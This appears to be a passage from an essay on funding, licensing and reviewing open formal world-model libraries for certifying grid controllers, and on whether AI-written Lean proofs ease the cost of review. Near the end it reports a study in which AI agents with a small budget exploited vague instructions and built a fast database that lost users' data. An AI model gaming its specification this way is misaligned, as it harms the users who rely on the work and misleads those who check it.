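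A commercial-use licence would let anyone read the models but charge companies that sell products certified against them. The library could easily tell if a company had used its text, because the proof behind a certificate shows which components it relies on. But copyright protects a model's text, not the physics it describes, so a company could write its own version. The industry would then have several generator models, each with its own mistakes and fewer reviewers. The fee would also mean the library was no longer open source in the usual sense. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of digital products, defines free and open-source software partly as software that anyone may freely use and redistribute. Volunteers and public funders who expect an open licence might stop contributing.

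Firms can't copy support, because it consists of an expert's time. But the library has to pay for that time, and a rival that spends nothing on the models can offer the same help for less. Selling support would probably leave little money for reviews, and it would give the library a reason to keep its documentation confusing.

A protected name is more promising. If only controllers that pass a test may carry the library's name, customers who can't read a proof can still learn something from the name. Trade mark law generally lets a company that doesn't pay say truthfully which models it used. The name can also improve safety, because the library can use it to stop a company from passing off an altered generator model as the reviewed version.

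### Early updates and error notices

Making non-members wait six months for a new battery component does little harm. They can keep using the old components, and their existing certificates remain as good as before. The library would have to forbid members from passing the new component on, which an ordinary open licence would allow.

Delaying an error notice is much more dangerous. Suppose the maintainers learn that real generators can lose 20 per cent of their output in a minute, which the model rules out. If they tell members immediately and everyone else six months later, non-members' controllers will run for those six months on certificates the maintainers know to be unreliable. If each non-member's controller has a 1 in 200 chance per month of causing a £50 million blackout, the delay causes an expected £1.5 million of damage per non-member. That is more than the £1.05 million each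 firm saved in dues, and most of the damage falls on people who had no say in whether the firm joined.

The delay would also weaken the certificates of firms that do pay. A grid operator could not tell whether the models behind a new certificate contained an error that the maintainers had disclosed only to members. Operators would have to join the consortium or treat every certificate with suspicion. Some firms would hear about the error from friends at member companies, but informal warnings are not a reliable way to prevent blackouts.

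Maintainers have good reason to delay a public notice if an attacker could exploit the error, and they might first warn every affected firm privately. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out when authorities may delay passing on reports of software vulnerabilities on cybersecurity grounds. A firm's failure to pay would not justify delay on those grounds.

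The library could instead warn everyone for free and charge for the improved model. The maintainers would immediately publish the error and a crude correction, such as a model in which a generator can lose any amount of output at any time. The corrected model would be sound, but many controllers would no longer earn a certificate against it. Members would also receive a more precise model and help with new proofs. A non-member would know that it could no longer rely on its certificate, and it could switch to the kind of backup system that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. It might keep the main controller running anyway, so the maintainers should also send notices directly to grid operators.

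### Selling a signature

The FreeBSD Foundation, a charity that supports a free operating system, has charged for an attestation while leaving the underlying work open. The attestation covers the security of FreeBSD's development process and was produced to help companies that sell to the US government (FreeBSD Foundation, 2024). Anyone can read FreeBSD's code, but the foundation released the attestation only to partners that had contributed at its "Silver" level or above. According to Wallace (2025) in the online discussion *Kicking off the CRA Attestations project*, the foundation marked each copy with the recipient's name and a footer stating that only that company could use it for compliance. The foundation consulted a lawyer and thought these measures were enough.

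Some users disliked the arrangement, and one began an online thread called *why does FreeBSD only offer trustworthiness and transparency to people who donate*, asking what the foundation was withholding from ordinary users. The question would be more serious for a model library that kept its reviews private, because every user needs to know if a reviewer finds that the generator model fails in very cold weather.

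The library should therefore publish the review and sell only the right to rely on the signature, including compensation if the reviewers were careless. A copied attestation would be worth little, because customers could check a public register to see which firms it covered. Having to pay compensation would also make the signatory more careful, since a body that earns money from each attestation otherwise has a reason to sign too readily.

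Tobie Langel, another participant in *Kicking off the CRA Attestations project* (2025), doubts that anyone will pay much for claims about things that are already visible. Most of an attestation's price would therefore probably have to come from the compensation. A library would then need enough reserves or insurance to pay if many certificates failed at once.

### Confidential auditors and zero-knowledge proofs

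Others think firms can keep a model secret and still earn trust. For example, a firm might have an excellent grid model that it built from data it cannot publish. Ammann wants ways for outsiders to check certificates without seeing sensitive information.

One way to limit access is to hire an auditor who promises not to disclose the model, reads it and reports whether it is sound. Very few people then see the model, so errors are easier to miss. If each reader independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, a single auditor misses it 70 per cent of the time, but ten readers all miss it only 3 per cent of the time. Openness helps only if people read the model, however. The Heartbleed bug was in public code for two years before anyone reported it, and a paid auditor who reads every line may find more errors than a large group of people who could read the model but don't.

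A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. Anna then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

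A firm with a hidden world model could do something similar:

1. The firm publishes a commitment to its model M. This is a short string of characters that does not reveal M, but that the firm cannot later match to a different model.
2. The firm finds an ordinary certificate that its controller C meets the specification φ in M.
3. The firm converts the checker's work into a large set of equations, which have a solution only if the checker accepts the certificate. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a solution, and that the model in the solution matches the commitment.
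4. The grid operator runs a program that accepts or rejects this proof.

If the program accepts, the operator knows that C meets φ in the committed model, but not what that model assumes. A firm could commit to a model in which generators never fail. Its proof would be valid, but its controller might still black out a city the first time a generator failed.

The firm could also prove facts about the hidden model, for instance that it allows every event in the operator's records. The operator would have to withhold those records until the firm had committed to a model, so that the firm couldn't fit the model to them. If 10,000 randomly chosen hourly records all passed, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the model was wrong in fewer than about 3 hours in 10,000. But in the earlier example, a 99 per cent guarantee over a year required an error rate of one in a million. Testing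 for that would take about 3 million records, or more than 340 years of hourly readings from one grid.

An open model has to pass the same tests, but engineers can also read it and ask whether its equations follow from physics and whether it omits a rare kind of failure. That is the main reason to keep world models open even if zero-knowledge proofs come to need little computation.

These proofs are better suited to hiding a controller. The library could publish M and φ, and a firm could prove that its secret controller is safe in M. The operator would still have to confirm that the firm had installed that controller. Ammann also mentions confidential computing, in which a protected part of a processor runs the checker on secret files and signs the result. She thinks both methods need further work before they can handle certificates of this size and kind.

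### What insurers accept

Insurers already estimate their losses from hurricanes, floods and earthquakes using catastrophe models that they cannot fully inspect. Companies such as RMS and AIR, which both sponsored the open earthquake models, sell licences to their catastrophe models and keep much of the code and data secret.

The Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, a British non-profit, is partly open. Its members, mainly insurers, reinsurers and brokers, fund free software that runs catastrophe models and a common format for data on insured property. Many of the models that run on Oasis are proprietary.

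| | Proprietary systems | Oasis |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Insurers, through licence fees | Members, through subscriptions, and users of any proprietary models |
| Who can inspect | Clients see documentation and results, and regulators' experts may see more in confidence | Anyone can read the software that calculates losses, but each model's owner controls access to the model |
| What EU regulators accept | A model that the insurer can justify | The same |

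Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer that uses an outside model to calculate how much capital it needs must meet the same standards as if it had built the model itself, even if the seller keeps details of the model secret. In Florida, a state commission has reviewed hurricane models since the 1990s, and its experts examine trade secrets in confidence. Florida also paid for a public hurricane model, which its regulators can compare with the private ones.

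Some customers, such as insurers, will therefore trust a model they can't read. But an insurer that underestimates hurricanes loses its own money, so it is a more careful customer than a seller of grid controllers, who bears little of the cost of a blackout. Insurers can also compare several models and hold extra capital in case they are all wrong. A certificate, by contrast, gives a firm bound, which one hidden omission in the model can make worthless.

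A grid library that copied Oasis would have an open modelling language and several closed generator models. The models' owners could charge for them, so nobody would need to collect dues to fund them. But each model would need its own confidential auditor, and one firm could no longer build on improvements that another had paid for.

### A legal duty to check components

Regulators can increase the demand for attestations without making anything secret. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate other people's components, including free ones, so that the components don't compromise a product's security.

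A similar duty could greatly increase what firms would pay for a review. In the earlier example, a £500,000 review of the generator model was worth only £100,000 to each of twenty firms. If the law required each firm to check the model, and its only alternative was a £500,000 review of its own, it would pay £50,000 for a shared attestation. The library would receive £1 million from the twenty firms, twice the cost of the review.

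The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have created one. The timeline on the Commission's implementation page, *Cyber Resilience Act*, lists no such programme, though slides from FOSDEM, an open-source conference, mention a forthcoming study. The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main obligations begin on 11 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

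Supporters see attestations as a way to fund open-source projects. *Could Compliance Costs Sustain FOSS?* (Black) suggests that manufacturers could provide sustained funding in return for lower compliance costs, while the software stays free to use. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) supports free basic attestations and optional higher levels, with manufacturers paying the projects directly.

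Jordan Maris of the Open Source Initiative worried that companies would simply wait for others to pay. In October 2025, in *Kicking off the CRA Attestations project*, he suggested a variation on an assurance contract. A project might ask for €1,000 a month, and manufacturers might pledge €50 each. If the pledges reach the goal, everyone gets the attestation. Otherwise, only paying manufacturers get it, and those that didn't pledge pay double, or €100. Let q be the chance that the others reach the goal without a particular manufacturer. If it needs the attestation, pledging is cheaper than waiting when

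50 < 100(1 − q)

so it should pledge if q is below one half. The scheme would therefore work better for projects that people expect to struggle than for popular ones, where each manufacturer can count on the others. Felix Reda added that the money should pay for improving the software as well as checking it. A model library would need the same rule, because an attestation fee that covered only the review would leave nothing for repairing the generator model.

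Neag, a policy adviser at the Open Source Security Foundation, calls such ideas "pay-to-comply" in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*. Neag fears that organisations would help only their paying members and that customers would distrust unfunded projects, however good their code was. Neag also argues that signed statements soon go out of date, and prefers security records that computers produce and check automatically. A formal library could produce many such records, but its models would still need review.

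Many open-source projects would also struggle to find anyone to sign. FOSDEM's *Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence* reports that hundreds of thousands of widely used packages have no organisation responsible for them. A consortium that maintained a single model library could avoid this problem.

Charging can also change an organisation's legal position. In the 2025 discussion, Steve Millidge asked whether charging for attestations would make an open-source project a manufacturer, with all the duties of one. Another participant replied that the software would remain free. The Act treats charging more than cost for technical support as a possible sign of commercial supply, but gives some protection to non-profits that spend any surplus on their non-profit aims. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) reports that even donations can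 count as commercial if they are in effect a condition of receiving the software or its updates.

A world model used only in a proof is not part of the finished product, so the EU Cyber Resilience Act may not cover it. If a similar law did cover such models, selling early error notices could make the library a manufacturer. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations*, manufacturers must correct vulnerabilities without undue delay, in particular through free security updates. The library would then have to give away the corrections it had planned to sell.

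## Whether machine-written proofs end the shortage

Taxes, dues and pledges are ways to share a large cost. If AI can write a library for a few hundred dollars, firms may not need to share the cost. Each firm could have its own library, or one company could easily pay for a library that everyone uses.

### The case that the problem is disappearing

*VERIBASE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns programming exercises into a library. An AI model writes a program for each exercise and proves that the program meets its specification. The system then generalizes the programs and theorems, merges those that overlap and checks the result in Lean. From 4,191 exercises it produced 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems. The AI model fees came to about $431, or 9 cents per piece of code or theorem.

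The library also helped AI models complete more tasks in three tests of verified programming, raising the average from 63 to 73 per cent. For a fourth test, based on real software projects, Zhang and colleagues removed the human-written supporting theorems and had their system build replacements for $19. One model completed 81 per cent of the tasks with the replacements and 84 per cent with the originals.

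AI can also work on a much larger scale. The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom, a start-up valued at $1.6 billion, used AI agents to translate the project's 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean.

Agents have even written something close to a world model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents described in Lean how an Arm processor carries out instructions and uses memory. They then wrote 5.3 million lines to prove that the encryption code in the messaging app Signal behaves as intended on that processor.

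Lower costs would shrink the funding gap in the twenty-firm example. Suppose a pound buys ten times as much library as before, and let G be what the library would have cost at the old prices, in millions of pounds. The large firm now pays until

3/(1 + G) = 1/10

which gives G = 29. It spends £2.9 million and gets more than the £21 million library that was best for all twenty firms at the old prices. The best level rises as well, but the firms now reach 74 per cent of the best possible net benefit without any cooperation, up from 47 per cent.

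### What the low prices leave out

The $431 covers only the fees for the AI model, including those for failed attempts. It leaves out the researchers' time, the computers that ran Lean and the work of preparing the exercises, each of which came with a formal specification. Zhang and colleagues also expect experts to go on reviewing and maintaining such libraries. More than half of their library concerns lists, and a program that sorts a list doesn't have to match anything outside the computer.

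Mehta does not report what licence Axiom's library has or who will maintain it. If the licence is open, other people can repair the library when Axiom moves on, although somebody will have to pay them. If it is closed, Axiom can charge for access, and customers whose own proofs depend on its code will find it hard to leave.

A formal model library has four main costs, and AI has not reduced them equally.

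| Cost | What it pays for | Has it fallen? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Definitions, equations and proofs | Yes, a great deal |
| Computer checking | Running a proof checker | Yes, to minutes even for some very long proofs |
| Review | Expert judgement of definitions, statements and design | Perhaps a little per item, but there are more items |
| Validation | Measurements of the real object | Little sign of it for physical systems |

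If writing and checking make up half the cost of every component and both become free, a pound buys only twice as much library. The large firm then spends £2.5 million, and the twenty firms reach 60 per cent of the best net benefit. This improvement is much smaller than if all four costs had fallen by nine-tenths.

Checking a formal proof is already fast. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a new checker gets through all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. But compiling a very long proof can still require a powerful machine. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his computer ran out of memory when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company had to give him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

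### The Riemann Hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, volunteers certified that it was correct. They had answered four questions:

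1. Is the statement right? Alpöge used mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid? Several proof checkers accepted it.

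*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another took 28 minutes.

Computers could answer the last three questions, but the first needed people, who had done the work before Alpöge published anything. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the hypothesis and the theory behind it to mathlib. The European Research Council supported Loeffler. Alpöge's code depends directly only on mathlib. If he had written his own definition of the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis, experts would have had to check it before trusting the result. Even a company with one of the world's best AI systems benefited from a definition that other people had written and reviewed.

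A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. The post also discusses 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

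Experts can also disagree about whether a proved theorem is the one that matters, and running the checker again would not settle that disagreement. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that OpenAI's result on a famous physics problem is a weak kind of existence proof that the official problem description specifically excludes.

A valid proof may also still need explaining. Alpöge told reporters that he was publishing a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

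The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually easy case for reviewers, because its statement is short and mathlib already contained it. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI agents write. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. A certificate for a grid controller would be more like this second case, since its statement includes every equation in the models of lines, generators and demand.

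### Sixty-one poor definitions

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied what happens when an expert reviews AI-written Lean code for inclusion in a library. ("Sorry" marks a missing proof in Lean.) They wrote the statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in geometry, and gave Claude Code, an AI programming agent, a textbook proof to follow. After nine days of work, the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. Claude usage for the whole project, including later revisions, would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, but the researchers paid for a $200 subscription instead.

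One of them, an expert in Lean and mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the result. The proof was valid, but the reviewer thought only one of the agent's 62 definitions was good enough to reuse. One definition just gave a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of a space. Others covered only the case the proof needed, so a later user would have to start again or connect the narrow version to a more general one.

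The agents spent about two weeks responding to the review. They did well with specific requests, such as removing an unnecessary assumption from a theorem, but they rarely found similar problems themselves, and their definitions did not noticeably improve.

The study covers a single project, and its only reviewer was also one of the researchers. Newer AI systems may do better. Axiom at first relied on an in-house expert to teach its agents good taste, and its chief executive told Mehta that the agents had since learned it on their own, but that is a company's view of its own product. The study's findings also fit how the agents worked. An agent can immediately check in Lean whether a proof is valid, but a poor definition may cause no trouble until someone tries to use it for something else. In a model library, an agent might define a sudden loss of output only for gas generators because its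 proof needs nothing more. A firm with wind turbines would then need a new definition and a new review.

At the study's rough rate of 5,000 lines a week, one expert would need 3,200 weeks, or more than sixty years, to read 16 million lines. Reviewers can leave the proofs to the checker and read only the essential definitions. In the finite-groups example, these made up about 2 per cent of the Tau Ceti code that the statement imported. If the same share applied to Axiom's library, the expert would need about 72 weeks. A well-funded organisation could manage that, but it would cost far more than $431.

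### More work for the same reviewers

The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* describes the review queue as the main limit on mathlib's growth. It puts the backlog at about 300 proposed changes, or six for each recognised reviewer. The Initiative's target for September 2026 was to respond within a week in 90 per cent of review rounds. A change may go through several rounds, so even if reviewers met the target, a contributor could wait much longer for a final decision.

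AI tools are adding to the queue, according to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. The same thing is happening elsewhere in open source. Lamb's *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) reports that open proposals to DataFusion, a free program for querying data, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted twelve in less than three hours. Lorenzo Stoakes, a senior reviewer for the Linux kernel, gave up some of his duties after low-quality AI work grew to about half of the submissions he saw, according to *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* in Tom's Hardware.

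A firm that submits a component pays for the writing but usually not for the review. Suppose a firm would gain £100 from having a minor component in the library, and a review costs £400. If writing the component costs £2,000, the firm won't write it. If an AI agent can write it for £5, the firm submits it and gains £95, but the library spends £400 on the review. The total cost then exceeds the total benefit unless other users value the component at more than £305. Cheap writing therefore makes it more important to charge a submission fee or require submitters to review other components in return.

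Machine-written code also removes a useful signal. Lamb used to review every contribution carefully because the effort of writing one showed that the author cared about the project. Now a reviewer can't tell from neat code whether anybody thought about it.

AI can also help reviewers. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which AI users said it cut their review time by more than 40 per cent. A cut of 40 per cent lets the same reviewers handle two-thirds more submissions. At DataFusion, however, the number of accounts making their first proposal each month more than tripled between June and October. The savings are also self-reported, and they shrink as the work gets harder.

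The quality of submissions may improve. In 2025, poor AI-written security reports overwhelmed curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By April 2026, its lead developer said those reports had stopped and he was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI. But a flaw in a program is often easy to confirm by running the program, whereas a reviewer told that a model of a generator omits a type of failure may have to find out whether real generators fail that way.

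### A library with lower standards

One response is to stop holding machine-written proofs to mathlib's standards. In *sloplib*, an online discussion he started in February, Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a separate version of mathlib. Its proofs might be ten times as long as an expert's, but AI could use the library to state and prove theorems in areas mathlib had not reached. Buzzard was asking for a clear argument against the idea and was not proposing to build the library.

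Several participants brought up the cost of computing. Joseph Myers suggested that if every level of a proof is ten times too long, a proof with n levels could be 10ⁿ times too long, or a thousand times for three levels. Chris Birkbeck thought mathematicians could use such a library to try out definitions before adding the best ones to mathlib. But he worried that people might stop contributing to mathlib once a poor version of a result existed, and that anyone who improved it might not get proper credit.

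They also disagreed about how much work it takes to review definitions. Buzzard thought experts would have to verify the important ones but that this would not take much time. Chris Henson, who mostly reads formal computer science, said he spent a lot of effort on any definition AI had helped write. Ilin and Nugent's results support Henson on whether definitions are ready to reuse, but are less relevant to whether they are correct, because a correct definition can still be badly designed.

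Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already planned a library of this kind, called "merely-true", but as of February they had not launched it. The Lean FRO now runs Tau Ceti, which has some of the same features. Mathematicians choose its goals, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each change against published criteria. The organisation is also building Palomar, a registry that records the exact statement of each verified result, the libraries it depends on and any review comments.

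A formal model library could safely relax its standards for proofs. If a new certificate uses only models and specifications that experts have already reviewed, as Alpöge's proof used mathlib's statement, the checker can do most of the remaining verification. The library's reviewers could then focus on new definitions. Letting AI reviewers approve a new generator model on their own would be much riskier, because a valid certificate could still describe a machine that doesn't exist.

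### Private copies and rival models

Firms may leave the shared library if machines make proofs easy to write. In the *sloplib* discussion, Bryan Wang predicted that AI companies would each keep a private copy, especially when they were competing for a major result.

Suppose a generator model used to cost £3 million to write and £1.5 million to review and validate. A firm that would gain £2 million from a version designed around its own controller would have lost money by building one. If writing becomes almost free, the private version costs about £1.5 million and the firm builds it. If all twenty firms do the same, they spend £30 million reviewing and validating twenty models of the same machine, when they could have spent £1.5 million on one shared model. Some would probably skip part of that work instead. Each model would also have fewer users to notice its mistakes.

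Rival versions do have one advantage, since one can catch errors that another misses. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean's official proof checker accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda, a checker written independently, didn't have that bug. An old version of nanoda accepted the proof because of a different bug, but its developers had already fixed that one, so the current version offered protection. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official checker's bug because its developer had based that part on the official code.

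Comparing two grid models could reveal errors in the same way. If one allows a generator to lose 20 per cent of its output in a minute and the other doesn't, a program can find the disagreement, and engineers then know what to measure. AI makes a second model much cheaper to write. But the people writing it would have to use different sources, and preferably a different AI system, or both models might leave out the same failure. A shared model and one or two independent alternatives would provide most of this benefit without the cost of twenty private versions.

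### Measurements that no proof supplies

A certificate proves something only about its model. Lean would accept a model in which a generator can lose 20 per cent of its output in a minute, and it would also accept one in which the generator can't. Only evidence from real generators can show which model is wrong.

The processor model for Signal partly avoids this problem because, like the RISC-V model, it describes chips that manufacturers design to a written standard. Even so, the agents flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to review, which is 53,000 lines if the percentage refers to all 5.3 million.

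Measurement can be slow even inside a computer. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to design fast databases. Testing the speed of one design under different conditions took about four hours, so the search took weeks. They doubt that better AI will solve this, because a test takes the same time however clever the designer is. Better AI might still need fewer tests, and they propose using it to reject weak designs before testing them.

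Zheng and colleagues also found that agents exploit vague instructions. With a budget of $50, the agents built a database that was fast but lost some of the data users had saved. Zheng and colleagues therefore want a shared library of reviewed specifications that agents can combine into precise requirements. Under their plan, a shared library becomes more useful as programming gets cheaper.

AI could help validate a grid model by searching old records for unusual events or choosing which generators to test, but it can't shorten the wait for new data, such as readings from another winter. Sharing data helps more, because firms can collect it at the same time. In the earlier example, confirming an error rate of one in a million required about 340 years of hourly readings from one grid. If twenty grids used the same type of generator and shared their records, they would have enough readings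 in 17 years. Twenty firms that validated private models with only their own data would each still need 340 years.

### Evidence that would change the picture

Someone could repeat Ilin and Nugent's study with newer AI systems and have independent experts judge the definitions without knowing who wrote them. If the experts found the AI's definitions about as reusable as those of experienced mathlib contributors, the library would need much less expert time for design.

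Testing AI reviewers would require models with known errors. Researchers could plant one error in each of 300 models, choosing errors like those that human reviewers have missed. If an AI reviewer found all 300, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 in 100 errors of that kind. It would also have to raise few false alarms, since people would need to investigate them. In everyday use, a shorter queue at mathlib despite more submissions would suggest that review took less human work per submission, as long as there were no more reviewers and users did not later find more mistakes.

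Models have to be validated against events that happen after they are built. One team could use AI to build generator models from existing documents and records, while another built models from a full programme of new measurements. Both would fix their models in advance and compare them with the generators' behaviour over the next two years. If the AI-built models ruled out no more of the events that happened than the measured models did, and were precise enough for useful controllers to be certified, validation would have become cheap for common events. Rare failures would need a larger trial. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that affects a given generator once in ten years, the teams would have to follow fifteen generators for two years. For a failure that happens once in a thousand years, they would need 1,500 generators, far more than most firms could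 observe alone.
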